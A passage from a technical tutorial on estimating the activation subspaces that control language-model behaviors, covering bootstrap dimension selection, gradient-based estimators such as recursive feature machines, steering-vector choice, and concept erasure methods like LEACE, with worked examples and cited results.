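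A permutation test is simpler. The test of $k=0$ shuffles the labels many times, reruns the estimator each time, and counts how often the shuffled data give a leading eigenvalue at least as large as the real one. With matched pairs, the shuffle should only swap labels within a pair. The test for a further direction keeps each prompt's label together with its projection onto the first $k$ directions, and shuffles the rest of the whitened activation among the prompts. This version assumes that the projection and the rest are independent, as they are for Gaussian activations. Neither version works for SIR when $r\geq n-1$, because its eigenvalue is 1 in every shuffle.

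### Bootstrap stability and the ladle

One can also choose the dimension by checking which estimated subspaces are stable across bootstrap samples, each consisting of $n$ prompts drawn with replacement from the original $n$. As *Determining the Number of Common Functional Factors with Twice Cross-Validation* (2024) explains, eigenvectors vary little from sample to sample when their eigenvalues are far apart, and a lot when the eigenvalues are close together. The eigenvalues of irrelevant directions are all near zero, so adding one such direction usually makes the estimated subspace unstable.

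Luo and Li's *ladle estimator* (2016) combines stability with the eigenvalues. *Fréchet Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Random Objects* (2020) measures instability by

$$f_0(k)=\text{average over bootstrap samples of }\;1-\bigl|\det(B_k^\top B_k^*)\bigr|,$$

where $B_k$ and $B_k^*$ contain the first $k$ eigenvectors from the original and bootstrap samples. The determinant is, up to sign, the product of the cosines of the principal angles, so $f_0$ is 0 when the two subspaces coincide. The ladle estimator divides $f_0(k)$ by one plus the sum of all its values, adds the $(k+1)$th eigenvalue divided by one plus the sum of the eigenvalues, and picks the $k$ with the smallest total.

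Suppose the eigenvalues are 0.64, 0.32, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03, and the bootstrap gives the values of $f_0$ below.

| $k$ | $f_0(k)$ | Scaled instability | Scaled next eigenvalue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The estimate is two dimensions because a large eigenvalue remains with fewer and the subspace is unstable with more. According to *Order Determination for Tensor-valued Observations Using Data Augmentation* (2022), the ladle estimator is named for the shape of the plotted totals and does not require an estimate of the noise variance. *Sparse Fréchet Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Graphical Structure Among Predictors* (2023) uses 100 bootstrap samples and cites Luo and Li's proof that the estimate converges to the correct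 rank.

That proof concerns the rank of the estimator's matrix, which is smaller than the dimension of $S$ if the estimator misses directions. The bootstrap also worsens a shortage of data, since a sample drawn from 400 prompts contains only about 253 different ones. Reducing the activations to a few dozen components first therefore makes sense.

### Splitting the data

Each choice that depends on the labels can make a useless direction look good. For example, if a researcher tries 100 useless classifiers on 200 balanced prompts and keeps the best, its accuracy on those prompts will be about 59% on average, although its accuracy on new prompts is 50%. With 1,000 labeled prompts, one reasonable procedure is:

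1. Split the prompts into 500 for estimation, 200 for selection and 300 for testing. Keep matched pairs and paraphrases in the same part. If the direction is supposed to work on new topics, keep whole topics together too.
2. Use the estimation prompts for the slice means and class covariances. Compute $\hat\Sigma$ and the principal components from the same prompts, or from unlabeled ones that do not overlap with the other two parts.
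3. Run the permutation test and the ladle on the estimation prompts. Repeat every step that uses labels in each shuffle, and the whole calculation, including whitening, in each bootstrap sample.
4. Use the selection prompts to choose the layer, the number of components and $\tau$. If the dimension is to be chosen by its effect on behavior, that comparison belongs here as well.
5. Divide the estimation prompts in half, estimate the subspace separately in each half with the chosen settings, and report the principal angles between the two results.
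6. Fix the subspace and evaluate it once on the test prompts, alongside the mean difference and random subspaces of the same dimension.

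## Estimating the subspace from gradients

If a behavior depends on only a few directions, a small change to the activation $h$ orthogonal to those directions doesn't change the behavior's probability. The gradient of that probability with respect to $h$ therefore lies in the central subspace $S$ at every activation. Estimators based on this fact need neither the linearity condition nor the constant variance condition, but they do need gradients, which must be estimated from labels or computed from the model.

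### Why gradients span the subspace

Let $g(h)=\Pr(Y=1\mid h)$, and let the columns of $B$ span $S$. By the definition of $S$, there is a function $r$ of only $k$ numbers such that $g(h)=r(B^\top h)$. If $r$ is smooth, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla g(h)=B\,\nabla r(B^\top h),$$

which is a combination of the columns of $B$ and so lies in $S$. The average outer product of the gradients,

$$G=E\bigl[\nabla g(h)\,\nabla g(h)^\top\bigr]=B\,E\bigl[\nabla r\,\nabla r^\top\bigr]B^\top,$$

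therefore has all its columns in $S$.

The eigenvectors of $G$ with nonzero eigenvalues also cover every direction in $S$. Suppose some nonzero $v$ in $S$ had $Gv=0$. Then $v^\top Gv=E[(v^\top\nabla g)^2]$ would be zero, so the slope of $g$ along $v$ would be zero at practically every activation. The probability would not depend on the position along $v$, and we could drop $v$ from $S$ without losing information. This contradicts the definition of $S$ as the smallest subspace that keeps this information, so the eigenvectors span exactly $S$.

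The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the activations' distribution, but its last step requires the activations to fill a region of the space. In the earlier example with $h_2=h_1^2-1$, all activations lie on a parabola, so the data cannot determine the slope of $g$ perpendicular to it. A little noise around the parabola makes that slope identifiable in principle, but estimating it accurately could take a great many prompts.

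For a graded score, $g$ is the expected score and $G$ recovers only the central mean subspace. Yingcun Xia extended the approach to the whole central subspace in 2007.

### Averages of gradients and of their squares

Averaging the gradients themselves would be simpler, but it has the same weakness as the mean difference. For Gaussian activations, the average gradient is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the SIR direction.

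Squaring the gradients matters when a behavior appears at both extremes of $h_1$. A sharp threshold has no useful slope, so suppose the behavior's probability is the smooth function $g(h)=1-e^{-h_1^2/2}$, and the entries of $h$ are independent standard normals. The slope along $h_1$ is $h_1e^{-h_1^2/2}$, which is 0.61 at $h_1=1$ and −0.61 at $h_1=-1$. Slopes at opposite values of $h_1$ cancel, so the mean gradient is zero. Their squares are positive (0.37 at both points) and add up, so $G$ has an eigenvalue of 0.19 along $h_1$ and 0 in every other direction.

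The same reasoning applies where SAVE and directional regression fail. A behavior that occurs only when $|h_1|$ lies within a certain band can leave both the mean and the variance of $h_1$ unchanged, but its probability still changes with $h_1$ at the edges of the band.

### Local regression

Two estimators that Yingcun Xia and colleagues introduced in 2002 lead what Tian calls the forward regression family, which models the outcome given the predictors. The simpler one, *outer product of gradients*, estimates a slope around each prompt:

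1. For prompt $j$, give every other prompt $i$ a weight $w_{ij}$ that falls with the distance between $h_i$ and $h_j$.
2. Fit a plane to the labels near $h_j$ by choosing $a_j$ and $b_j$ to minimize
$$\sum_i w_{ij}\bigl[Y_i-a_j-b_j^\top(h_i-h_j)\bigr]^2 .$$
The vector $b_j$ estimates $\nabla g(h_j)$.
3. Average $b_jb_j^\top$ over the prompts and keep the leading eigenvectors.

*Minimum average variance estimation* (MAVE) makes all the local planes share one subspace. It replaces $b_j$ with $Bc_j$ and minimizes the sum over all prompts at once, alternating between updating $B$ and updating the local coefficients. Each local fit then has $k$ slopes instead of $d$, but the calculation takes longer.

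Both methods depend on having nearby prompts. If an activation has 4,096 independent standard normal entries, two prompts are typically about 90.5 apart, with a standard deviation of only about 1. Fitting a plane in 4,096 dimensions requires thousands of prompts, and weights broad enough to include that many will include nearly all prompts almost equally. The local fits then merge into one ordinary linear regression, whose slope is the SIR direction, and the estimate again misses the symmetric behavior. Real activations have uneven variances, so the problem is less extreme, but a researcher would still want to reduce the activations to a few dozen principal components first.

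### Networks with a narrow first layer

A neural network can replace the local planes. *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (Xu and Yu, 2025) studies networks whose first layer computes only the $k$ outputs $B^\top h$, before any nonlinear step. Every gradient of such a network lies in the span of $B$, so the first layer's weights directly estimate the subspace.

The network with the smallest expected squared error provably has a first layer that spans the central mean subspace, if the network is large enough and the expected outcome is continuous and cannot be reproduced from the wrong subspace. The estimate also provably converges as the sample grows. Both proofs are for the network that minimizes the error, which training may not find. The proofs also require noise of constant variance, whereas the variance of a 0-or-1 label changes with its probability.

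Their simulations compare the network with MAVE and the slicing methods. The table gives the average projector distance over 100 runs. The largest possible distances for its three rows are 1.41, 2 and 2.45.

| Outcome | Observations | Predictors | SIR | SAVE | MAVE | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth power of one predictor | 100 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Two smooth effects, strong noise | 200 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
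| Three directions, with a jump | 1,000 | 6 | 1.65 | 1.68 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The first row is a symmetric behavior, which SIR fails to detect, as expected. In the second, noise makes the forward regressions very inaccurate, and SAVE does much better. With a fifth as much noise, the network's error falls to 0.30, slightly below SAVE's 0.32. None of the simulations has more than 30 predictors, so they provide little evidence of how a network would perform with thousands.

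### Average gradients without a fitted predictor

Tian's estimator, the left side of the equation below, also turns out to be a gradient method. With $f$ for the density of the activations, integration by parts gives

$$E\bigl[-Y\,\nabla\log f(h)\bigr]=-\int g(h)\,\nabla f(h)\,dh=\int f(h)\,\nabla g(h)\,dh=E[\nabla g(h)],$$

provided that $g(h)f(h)$ vanishes far from the center. This is a version of Stein's lemma that holds beyond the Gaussian case. It yields the average slope without anyone having to fit a predictor, so it inherits the cancellation too, and a single symmetric label gives zero.

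With several labels, Tian stacks their average gradients in a matrix and uses its leading singular vectors to estimate $S$. For the model that first answers, then asks a clarifying question, then refuses as a coordinate rises, the label for questions contributes nothing, but the labels for answers and refusals both recover the coordinate. If only the label for questions is available, which is symmetric, one can use a second-order version of the lemma that involves second derivatives of the log density. Tian avoids this version because it converges much more slowly and those derivatives are hard to estimate from small samples.

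### Recursive feature machines

The gradient method that researchers have tried most on language models is the *recursive feature machine*. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, apply it to the activations of each layer separately. Its central object is the average gradient outer product (AGOP), which is $G$ with the gradient of a fitted predictor $\hat g$ in place of the true one:

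1. Start with the matrix $M=I$.
2. Measure the similarity of two activations by
$$K_M(h,h')=\exp\Bigl(-\tfrac1L\sqrt{(h-h')^\top M\,(h-h')}\Bigr),$$
where $L$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
3. Fit the predictor $\hat g(h)=\sum_i\alpha_iK_M(h,h_i)$ to the labels by kernel ridge regression, which solves a linear system for the weights $\alpha_i$.
4. Compute the gradient of $\hat g$ at each training activation, average the outer products, and make the result the new $M$.
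5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then keep the leading eigenvectors of $M$.

The update in step 4 addresses the shortage of neighbors. Once $M$ is large along $h_1$ and small elsewhere, two prompts with similar values of $h_1$ count as close even if they differ in thousands of other entries, and the next fit can pool them. But the first round runs before any update, and if its predictor responds mainly to irrelevant directions, later rounds may reinforce the mistake.

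Beaglehole and colleagues steer the model by adding the top eigenvector at every layer. For detection, they project each layer's activations onto its leading eigenvectors and train a second predictor on the combined projections.

### Results on language models

Combining layers helps any type of classifier, so the fairest test of the method itself uses the best single layer. The table shows F1 scores for Llama-3.1-8B. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms.

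| Benchmark | What the classifier detects | Recursive feature machine | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Hallucinated answers | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.927 |
| HaluEval, general | Hallucinations, using directions learned from question answering | 0.669 | 0.617 | 0.244 |
| FAVA | Text with at least one hallucination | 0.614 | 0.603 | 0.235 |
| HaluEval-Wild | Types of query that invite hallucination | 0.674 | 0.651 | 0.658 |
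| AgentHarm | Harmful requests | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.564 |
| ToxicChat | Toxic content | 0.566 | 0.648 | 0.609 |
| TruthGen | Untruthful content | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.872 |

The nonlinear method scores highest in four of the seven comparisons, but on FAVA and HaluEval-Wild its lead over linear regression is well within the variation between data splits. Most of the information these classifiers use therefore seems to be linear. The aggregated versions do better on most benchmarks. On HaluEval, the all-nonlinear version scored 0.939 and the all-linear version 0.931, while GPT-4o, asked to judge the same texts, scored 0.661.

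Beaglehole and colleagues compared the top AGOP eigenvector, as a steering vector, with vectors from linear regression, logistic regression, a principal component of differences, and the mean difference. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to translate Python programs into JavaScript, and GPT-4o rated the translations from 1 to 5. The AGOP vector did best overall, the two regressions beat the mean difference, and the principal component produced no valid translation. The researchers ran 15 of the translations rated 5, and 14 worked without changes. When the target language was Chinese, German or Spanish, all five methods did about equally well.

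The method also accepts graded scores. It produced a direction from Amazon reviews labeled with one to five stars, and this direction moved the average rating in generated reviews smoothly between the extremes.

The later version of this work appeared in *Science* on February 19, 2026, with a benchmark of 512 concepts, including fears, moods and places. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on one A100 graphics processor and required fewer than 500 training samples. Newer and larger models were also easier to steer, according to the same article.

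These results depend on which token's activations the estimator receives. In a follow-up, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) kept the method and the 512 concepts fixed in Llama-3.1-8B and took activations from each of four tokens at the end of the prompt template. The share of fears they could steer ranged from 9% to 75%. With the token used in the earlier work, they could steer 49.3% of all the concepts.

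The label in this benchmark records whether the prompt begins with an instruction, such as one to play someone who is afraid of marriage. Choosing the token that attended most to that instruction at each layer raised the success rate to 78.2%. Replacing the 0-or-1 label with the amount of attention to the instruction raised it above 90%. The new labels also improved linear regression, and the choice of token also affected how well the mean difference worked.

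Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion about steering strength. They tested AGOP, logistic and mean difference vectors on 11 tasks in four models. Letting the strength vary with the context gave the best average accuracy for every model and vector type. On several tasks, varying the strength made even a random direction work to some extent, so successful steering is weak evidence that an estimator has found the right subspace.

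### Errors in a predictor's gradients

A predictor can be accurate and still have badly wrong gradients. Take the symmetric example again, and suppose the fitted predictor is off by a small ripple in an irrelevant entry:

$$\hat g(h)=g(h)+0.01\sin(100\,h_2).$$

The fitted model's predictions are never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope along $h_2$ swings between −1 and 1, with an average square of 0.5. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) therefore ranks the irrelevant direction $h_2$ above $h_1$, whose eigenvalue is only 0.19. A stronger ridge penalty suppresses these ripples but also flattens real effects. Measuring accuracy on held-out prompts cannot detect the problem, but comparing the eigenvectors from two halves of the data may.

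The eigenvalues also depend on the scale of the entries. If two entries with standard deviations of 100 and 1 have the same effect per standard deviation, the first has a slope 100 times smaller and an eigenvalue 10,000 times smaller. Multiplying each gradient by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ before forming the outer product ranks directions by their effect per standard deviation instead, but requires estimating $\Sigma$.

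The choice of prompts also limits gradient methods. When $M=I$, the gradient of a kernel predictor at a training activation is a weighted sum of differences between training activations, and later rounds stay in the span of those differences. If topic or punctuation correlates with the label, even a perfect predictor has a nonzero gradient along the directions that encode it.

### Gradients of the model's own output

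The language model already computes the behavior from the activation, so a researcher can differentiate the model instead of a predictor. Let $q_x(a)$ be the probability that the model shows the behavior on prompt $x$ when the researcher overwrites the activation with $a$. One backward pass through the later layers gives the gradient of $q_x$ at the activation that $x$ produces. This gradient measures the causal effect of a very small change to the activation while the prompt and all earlier activations stay the same. For example, a direction that encodes a full stop may predict truthfulness, but the slope along it is zero if the later layers ignore it.

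*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that steering with the mean difference had no effect on some concepts that were present in the activations but not aligned with the model's output. Across concepts in three models, a measure of alignment with the output had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with steering efficiency.

Causal gradients describe the effect of small changes to the activations, but steering vectors are often large. Gradients of a probability also nearly vanish when the model is certain. Suppose the log-odds of refusal have the same slope on two prompts, but the refusal probability is 0.5 on the first and 0.9999 on the second. The slope of the probability is then 2,500 times smaller on the second prompt, and after squaring, the first counts about six million times as much. Differentiating the log-odds instead of the probability avoids this problem.

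Slopes that differ between prompts can also add directions outside the behavior-controlling subspace, because that subspace depends on the average over prompts, where the slopes may cancel. Finally, the behavior has to be a differentiable function of the activation. The probability of a particular next token is differentiable, but a judge's score for a sampled paragraph is not, because sampling picks discrete tokens.

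### Moving the mass of the Z boson

A model of particle collisions avoids the last difficulty, and its output is easier to measure than honesty or hostility. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues, 2026) uses ShellFlow, a network of about 3 million parameters trained on data from the Large Hadron Collider. ShellFlow generates the energies and directions of the particles in a collision by refining random noise in 200 steps. Some collisions produce a Z boson, which can decay into two muons. The muons' energies and directions determine the mass of the pair, and the masses of pairs that come from a Z boson cluster near 91 GeV (GeV is the unit physicists use for particle masses).

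Urquía-Calderón and colleagues wanted to move the Z peak and leave the rest of the mass spectrum alone. They generated a million muon pairs and computed the gradient of each pair's log mass with respect to the two muons' activations, which gave 256 numbers at each step. The gradients' lengths spanned about four orders of magnitude, so they rescaled each gradient to length one to keep a few pairs from dominating the averages. They then averaged the rescaled gradients' outer products separately for pairs near the Z mass, for two other resonances and for everything else.

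To choose a direction $\xi$ at each step, they applied the Fukunaga–Koontz criterion to these averages instead of to covariances of activations:

$$\max_{\xi}\;\frac{\xi^\top G_Z\,\xi}{\xi^\top(G_Z+G_{\text{other}})\,\xi}.$$

The selected direction has a large squared effect on Z pairs and a small one on all other pairs. The ratio averaged 0.91 at the steered layer, compared with about 0.3 for randomly chosen groups of pairs.

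Without steering, the fitted mass of the Z boson was 90.57 GeV. The gradients predict that adding the vectors with strength $\alpha$ multiplies the mass by $e^{0.122\alpha}$, which gives 62.8 GeV at $\alpha=-3$ and 130.6 GeV at $\alpha=3$. The measured mass ranged from 62 to 131 GeV. Random vectors of the same length left the mass between 89 and 92 GeV and disturbed the rest of the spectrum more.

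An appendix compares the criterion with the mean difference and Fisher's discriminant, at strengths that moved the Z peak by about the same amount. All three methods used the same gradients. The last column gives the average relative change in the number of pairs per mass interval below 60 GeV, where nothing should have changed.

| Method | What it looks for | Unwanted change |
|---|---|---|
| Fukunaga–Koontz | Large squared effect on Z pairs, small on others | 0.112 |
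| Mean difference | Largest gap between average effects | 0.363 |
| Fisher's discriminant | Largest gap relative to the spread within groups | 0.718 |

The mean difference allows strong effects of opposite sign on the other pairs because they cancel in the average. Fisher's discriminant limits the spread of those effects but allows all the other pairs to shift together. Penalizing the squared effect rules out both. The researchers first tried a mean difference and a linear probe built from activations, and these changed the spectrum in ways they could not interpret physically. They give no numbers for that attempt, so the comparison supports second moments of gradients, not second moments of activations.

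Ablating the direction broadened the Z peak by about 18%, compared with 1% to 4% for random directions, and changed the spectrum below 60 GeV by less than sampling noise. The model evidently uses this direction to form the peak, but not only this direction, since the peak did not disappear. Steering also broadened the peak, because the vectors moved some pairs further than others. In a second network with a different architecture, the same procedure changed the rest of the spectrum more, and the researchers could not determine why.

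## Using the subspace to steer and to ablate

Suppose the estimation has succeeded, and the behavior depends on the activation $h$ only through the score $\beta^\top h$. Because the entries of an activation are correlated, a vector other than $\beta$ can still be better to add to produce the behavior, or to project out to prevent it.

### The best vector to add

Adding a vector $v$ changes the score by $\beta^\top v$. Among vectors of a given length, the one parallel to $\beta$ changes it most. But length is a poor measure of how much an intervention disturbs the model. A step of length 1 is tiny along a direction in which activations vary by hundreds and enormous along one in which they hardly vary. Measuring the step after whitening corrects for this:

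$$\lVert v\rVert_{\Sigma}=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

This distance counts standard deviations instead of raw units. To find the best vector for a given distance, write the change in the score as

$$\beta^\top v=(\Sigma^{1/2}\beta)^\top(\Sigma^{-1/2}v).$$

The second factor is the whitened step, whose length is fixed, so the product is largest when this step is parallel to $\Sigma^{1/2}\beta$. That makes $v$ parallel to $\Sigma\beta$. Under the linearity condition, the mean difference $\delta$ is also parallel to $\Sigma\beta$, so it can be the best vector to add even though it lies outside $S$.

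In the earlier Gaussian example with correlation 0.8, $\beta=(1,0)$ and $\delta$ is proportional to $(1,0.8)$.

| Vector added | Change in $h_1$ per unit of length | Change in $h_1$ per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ | 1 | 0.6 |
| $\delta$ | 0.78 | 1 |

Adding $(1,0)$ to the average activation gives $h_1=1$ and $h_2=0$. Among real activations with $h_1=1$, $h_2$ has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6, so the edited activation has an unusually low $h_2$. Adding $(1,0.8)$ instead gives a typical activation with $h_1=1$.

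The trade-off becomes sharper when more entries are correlated with the one that matters. In the earlier example, 100 entries each have a correlation of 0.2 with that entry. Suppose they are related to each other only through it. Per standard deviation, adding $\beta$ changes the relevant entry by only 0.44, while adding $\delta$ changes it by 1. Per unit of length, $\beta$ changes it by 1 and $\delta$ by only 0.45.

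Which measure is better depends on the purpose. If other behaviors depend on $h_2$, adding $\beta$ avoids the changes to them that adding $\delta$ would cause. But the evidence that only $\beta^\top h$ matters comes from activations that prompts produce, and later layers may respond differently to unusual combinations of activation values. The best steering directions in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment were relatively close to $\delta$, which suggests that keeping activations close to those that prompts produce matters in practice.

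If $S$ has several dimensions, with the columns of $B$ as a basis, the smallest step that changes the scores $B^\top h$ by a chosen amount $c$ is

$$v=\Sigma B(B^\top\Sigma B)^{-1}c .$$

The matrix in front of $c$ is the one from the derivation of SIR, so under the linearity condition, $v$ is the average difference between activations whose scores differ by $c$.

The mean difference also has a natural strength, because adding $\delta$ once moves the average activation without the behavior onto the average with it. In the Gaussian example, this switches the behavior on for 89% of the prompts that lacked it. Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used this strength to make models that read images mention things not in the picture. At five times the strength, success collapsed when they added the vector in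 the last layers, although the scores of the target words kept rising. They suggest that such large steps disrupt text generation.

### Belrose's worst-case argument

Nora Belrose made a different case for the mean difference in a 2023 blog post for EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. It starts from the possibility that nobody knows $\beta$. The labels may contain errors, or the model may use a concept that is only correlated with the labeled one. Suppose later layers read the activation through some linear score $w^\top h+b$ with unknown $w$, and assume only that this score predicts the labels better than a constant guess. The argument then has three steps:

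1. The product $w^\top\delta$ must be positive. Otherwise the average score would be no higher with the behavior than without it. For the usual loss functions, replacing every score with the overall average would then do at least as well, so the score would not beat a constant.
2. Conversely, any $w$ with $w^\top\delta>0$ does beat a constant after suitable rescaling and shifting. The labels alone therefore can't rule out any such $w$.
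3. Adding $\delta$ raises the score for every $w$ that remains possible. For a vector pointing in any other direction, some possible $w$ gives a lower score.

In the Gaussian example, $w=(-1,2)$ is possible because its dot product with $(1,0.8)$ is 0.6. If the model used this $w$, adding $\beta=(1,0)$ would lower the score by 1.

The proof is correct, but it guarantees only the sign of the effect. The vector $w=(-0.79,1)$ is also possible, and with it, adding $(1,0.8)$ raises the score by only 0.01. Deng and colleagues cite Belrose's proof to justify their steering vectors. Their success rates at the best layer averaged 75% for emotions but 25% for abstract concepts such as justice. Considering every possible $w$ is also too pessimistic for a researcher with good evidence about $\beta$. Belrose notes that if the direction is known, adding it has the largest effect per unit of length.

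The assumption can fail, as it may in the attention heads where Torop and colleagues found inverted steering vectors. If later layers read such a head through a linear score, that score has $w^\top\delta<0$ and predicts the label worse than a constant. The argument also does not apply when $\delta$ is zero, because then no linear score beats a constant.

### Behaviors that no added vector can suppress

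Take again a standard normal $h_1$ and a behavior that is present when $|h_1|$ exceeds 0.6745, on half of the prompts. SAVE and directional regression find the right line here, but they can't say which way along it to push, because neither way reduces the behavior. A shift of $c$ changes its rate to

$$\Pr(|h_1+c|>0.6745),$$

which is smallest at $c=0$. The interval without the behavior already covers the densest part of the distribution, so any constant shift moves more activations out of it than into it. Reducing the behavior requires an edit that depends on the prompt, lowering $h_1$ when it is high and raising it when it is low. Ablation does this by setting $h_1$ to its mean of zero.

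| Edit | Behavior present at the extremes | Behavior present in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Add 1 or −1 to $h_1$ | 67% | 33% |
| Add 2 or −2 to $h_1$ | 91% | 9% |
| Halve $h_1$ | 18% | 82% |
| Set $h_1$ to its mean | 0% | 100% |

The last column describes a behavior like the clarifying questions discussed earlier. The effects are reversed for such a behavior. Ablation produces it on every prompt, and adding a vector suppresses it. A researcher who expects the opposite would conclude that the estimated direction was wrong.

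### Removing β and removing δ

For ablation, we must also choose between $\beta$ and $\delta$, and in the Gaussian example neither does everything one might want. Removing $\beta$ turns $(h_1,h_2)$ into $(0,h_2)$, so the model reads the same value of $h_1$ on every prompt and the behavior no longer varies. But $h_2$ still has a correlation of 0.8 with the original $h_1$, and its sign matches the original label 80% of the time.

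Removing $\delta$ leaves only the component at right angles to it, which is proportional to $0.8h_1-h_2$. The covariance of this combination with $h_1$ is $0.8-0.8=0$, and because the activations are Gaussian, what remains is independent of the original $h_1$ and of the label. However, the edited activation still has a first entry,

$$h_1'=\frac{0.8\,(0.8h_1-h_2)}{1.64},$$

whose variance is 0.086, or 8.6% of the original. Since the behavior depends only on the sign of this entry, it still occurs on half of the prompts, although which half no longer has anything to do with the original label. With a threshold of 1 instead of 0, removing $\delta$ would cut the rate from 16% to about 0.03%. Whether removing $\delta$ suppresses a behavior therefore depends on how far the threshold is from the mean.

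### LEACE

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023), achieves both aims. For a binary label, let $w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ be the SIR direction. The method replaces each activation with

$$h-\frac{w^\top(h-\mu)}{w^\top\delta}\,\delta .$$

It measures the signal along $w$ (the filter, in Haufe and colleagues' terms) and subtracts a matching amount of $\delta$ (the pattern). In the example, the result is $(0,\;h_2-0.8h_1)$. The first entry is constant, and the second is independent of the original $h_1$.

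| Edit | Variance left in $h_1$ | Best accuracy in recovering the label | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove $\beta$ | 0 | 80% | 1.00 |
| Remove $\delta$ | 0.086 | 50% | 1.78 |
| LEACE | 0 | 50% | 1.64 |

Belrose and colleagues prove that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. They also prove that, of all the affine edits (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that make the class means equal, LEACE changes the activations least. It can change them less than a perpendicular projection does, even though a perpendicular projection moves each point the shortest distance to a given line or plane. This is possible because making the means equal fixes only the direction that the edit must eliminate. The subspace on which the results lie can vary, and LEACE fits it to the data.

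*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary removal of $\delta$ is the same as LEACE if the activations have mean zero and identity covariance. For a binary label and centered activations, the two are also the same whenever $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. In the paper's experiments on replacing toxicity with helpfulness, a strong edit based on $\delta$ alone lowered a ten-point score for unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11, while the score after a LEACE-based edit was 8.47.

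Ignoring the covariance can also exaggerate how much a model depends on a concept. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models and measured how many bits the models used to encode each byte of text. LLaMA-7B normally used 0.69 bits, and removing random subspaces of the same dimension did not change this. Removing part-of-speech information with LEACE raised it to 1.73, and an earlier method that does not adjust for correlations raised it to 3.24. Predicting tokens from their frequencies alone takes 2.90 bits, so the earlier method must have destroyed much more than parts of speech.

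### What equal means leave behind

Making the class means equal does not remove all information about the label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can still rank the classes. Suppose the score is 0 on every prompt without the behavior, 1 on 90% of prompts with it, and −9 on the other 10%. Both classes average 0, but a random prompt with the behavior scores higher than a random prompt without it 90% of the time.

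LEACE shares SIR's blind spot as well. When a behavior occurs at both extremes, $\delta$ is zero and there is nothing for LEACE to remove. A researcher who has found $S$ with SAVE or directional regression can instead apply the same kind of edit to the whole subspace:

$$h\;\to\;h-\Sigma B(B^\top\Sigma B)^{-1}B^\top(h-\mu).$$

This sets every score in $B^\top h$ to its mean and makes the rest of the activation uncorrelated with the original scores. For Gaussian activations, the rest is then also independent of the label, so no classifier can recover the label from it.

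If the label is known, an even smaller edit makes the means equal. A second post from EleutherAI shows that the smallest such edit adds $(\pi-Y)\,\delta$, where $\pi$ is the share of positive examples. With balanced classes, this subtracts half of $\delta$ from each positive example and adds half to each negative one. The mean squared change in the Gaussian example is 1.04.

But the edit depends on the label, so it can leave new traces of the label. In the example, every activation whose edited $h_1$ exceeds 0.8 is labeled positive. The post warns that nonlinear information can increase, and reports preliminary experiments in which networks trained on the edited data often extracted the concept better than before. The edit also doesn't control the behavior, which still occurs on half of the prompts, and slightly more often among those that were negative before. If the label describes the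 response, the edit is also impractical, because the label isn't available until the model has responded.

### Removing to zero or to the mean

The usual ablation formula, $h-Ph$, sets the activation's coordinates in the subspace to zero. LEACE sets them to their means, and ordinary ablation can do the same:

$$h\;\to\;h-P(h-\mu).$$

Setting a coordinate to its mean and setting it to zero can have opposite effects when the mean is far from zero. Suppose $h_1$ has mean 5 and standard deviation 1, and a behavior is present when $h_1$ is more than 0.6745 from 5. Setting $h_1$ to its mean prevents the behavior on every prompt. Setting it to zero puts it five standard deviations from the mean, so the behavior always appears. A researcher who tried only zeroing might conclude that the direction promotes the behavior.

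Subtracting a fixed vector is additive steering with a negative strength, not ablation. When Deng and colleagues subtracted the vectors for objects visible in an image, the models mentioned these objects much less often, but the internal scores for the objects' names rose sharply in deep layers. Deng and colleagues suggest that the models were compensating with information from the image. This explanation is untested, but the result shows that a drop in a behavior doesn't imply that the information behind it is gone.

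### Why ablating one direction does not test necessity

Researchers often ablate the direction a classifier finds and take a small effect as evidence that the model doesn't need the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested whether the ablation actually removes the information by training a new classifier on the ablated activations. The experiments used five types of small networks on three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (parity), combining permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested.

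The new classifiers recovered the original accuracy to within two percentage points in 58 of 60 trained networks. In one parity network, accuracy was 98.7% before the ablation and 98.8% after it. Jiang explains this with the example of an activation that stores a binary value $y$ twice, as $(y,y)$. Ablating the first entry leaves $y$ readable from the second. The ablation therefore makes the model fail if later layers use the first entry, even though $y$ is still present, and has no effect if they use the second, even though the model needs $y$.

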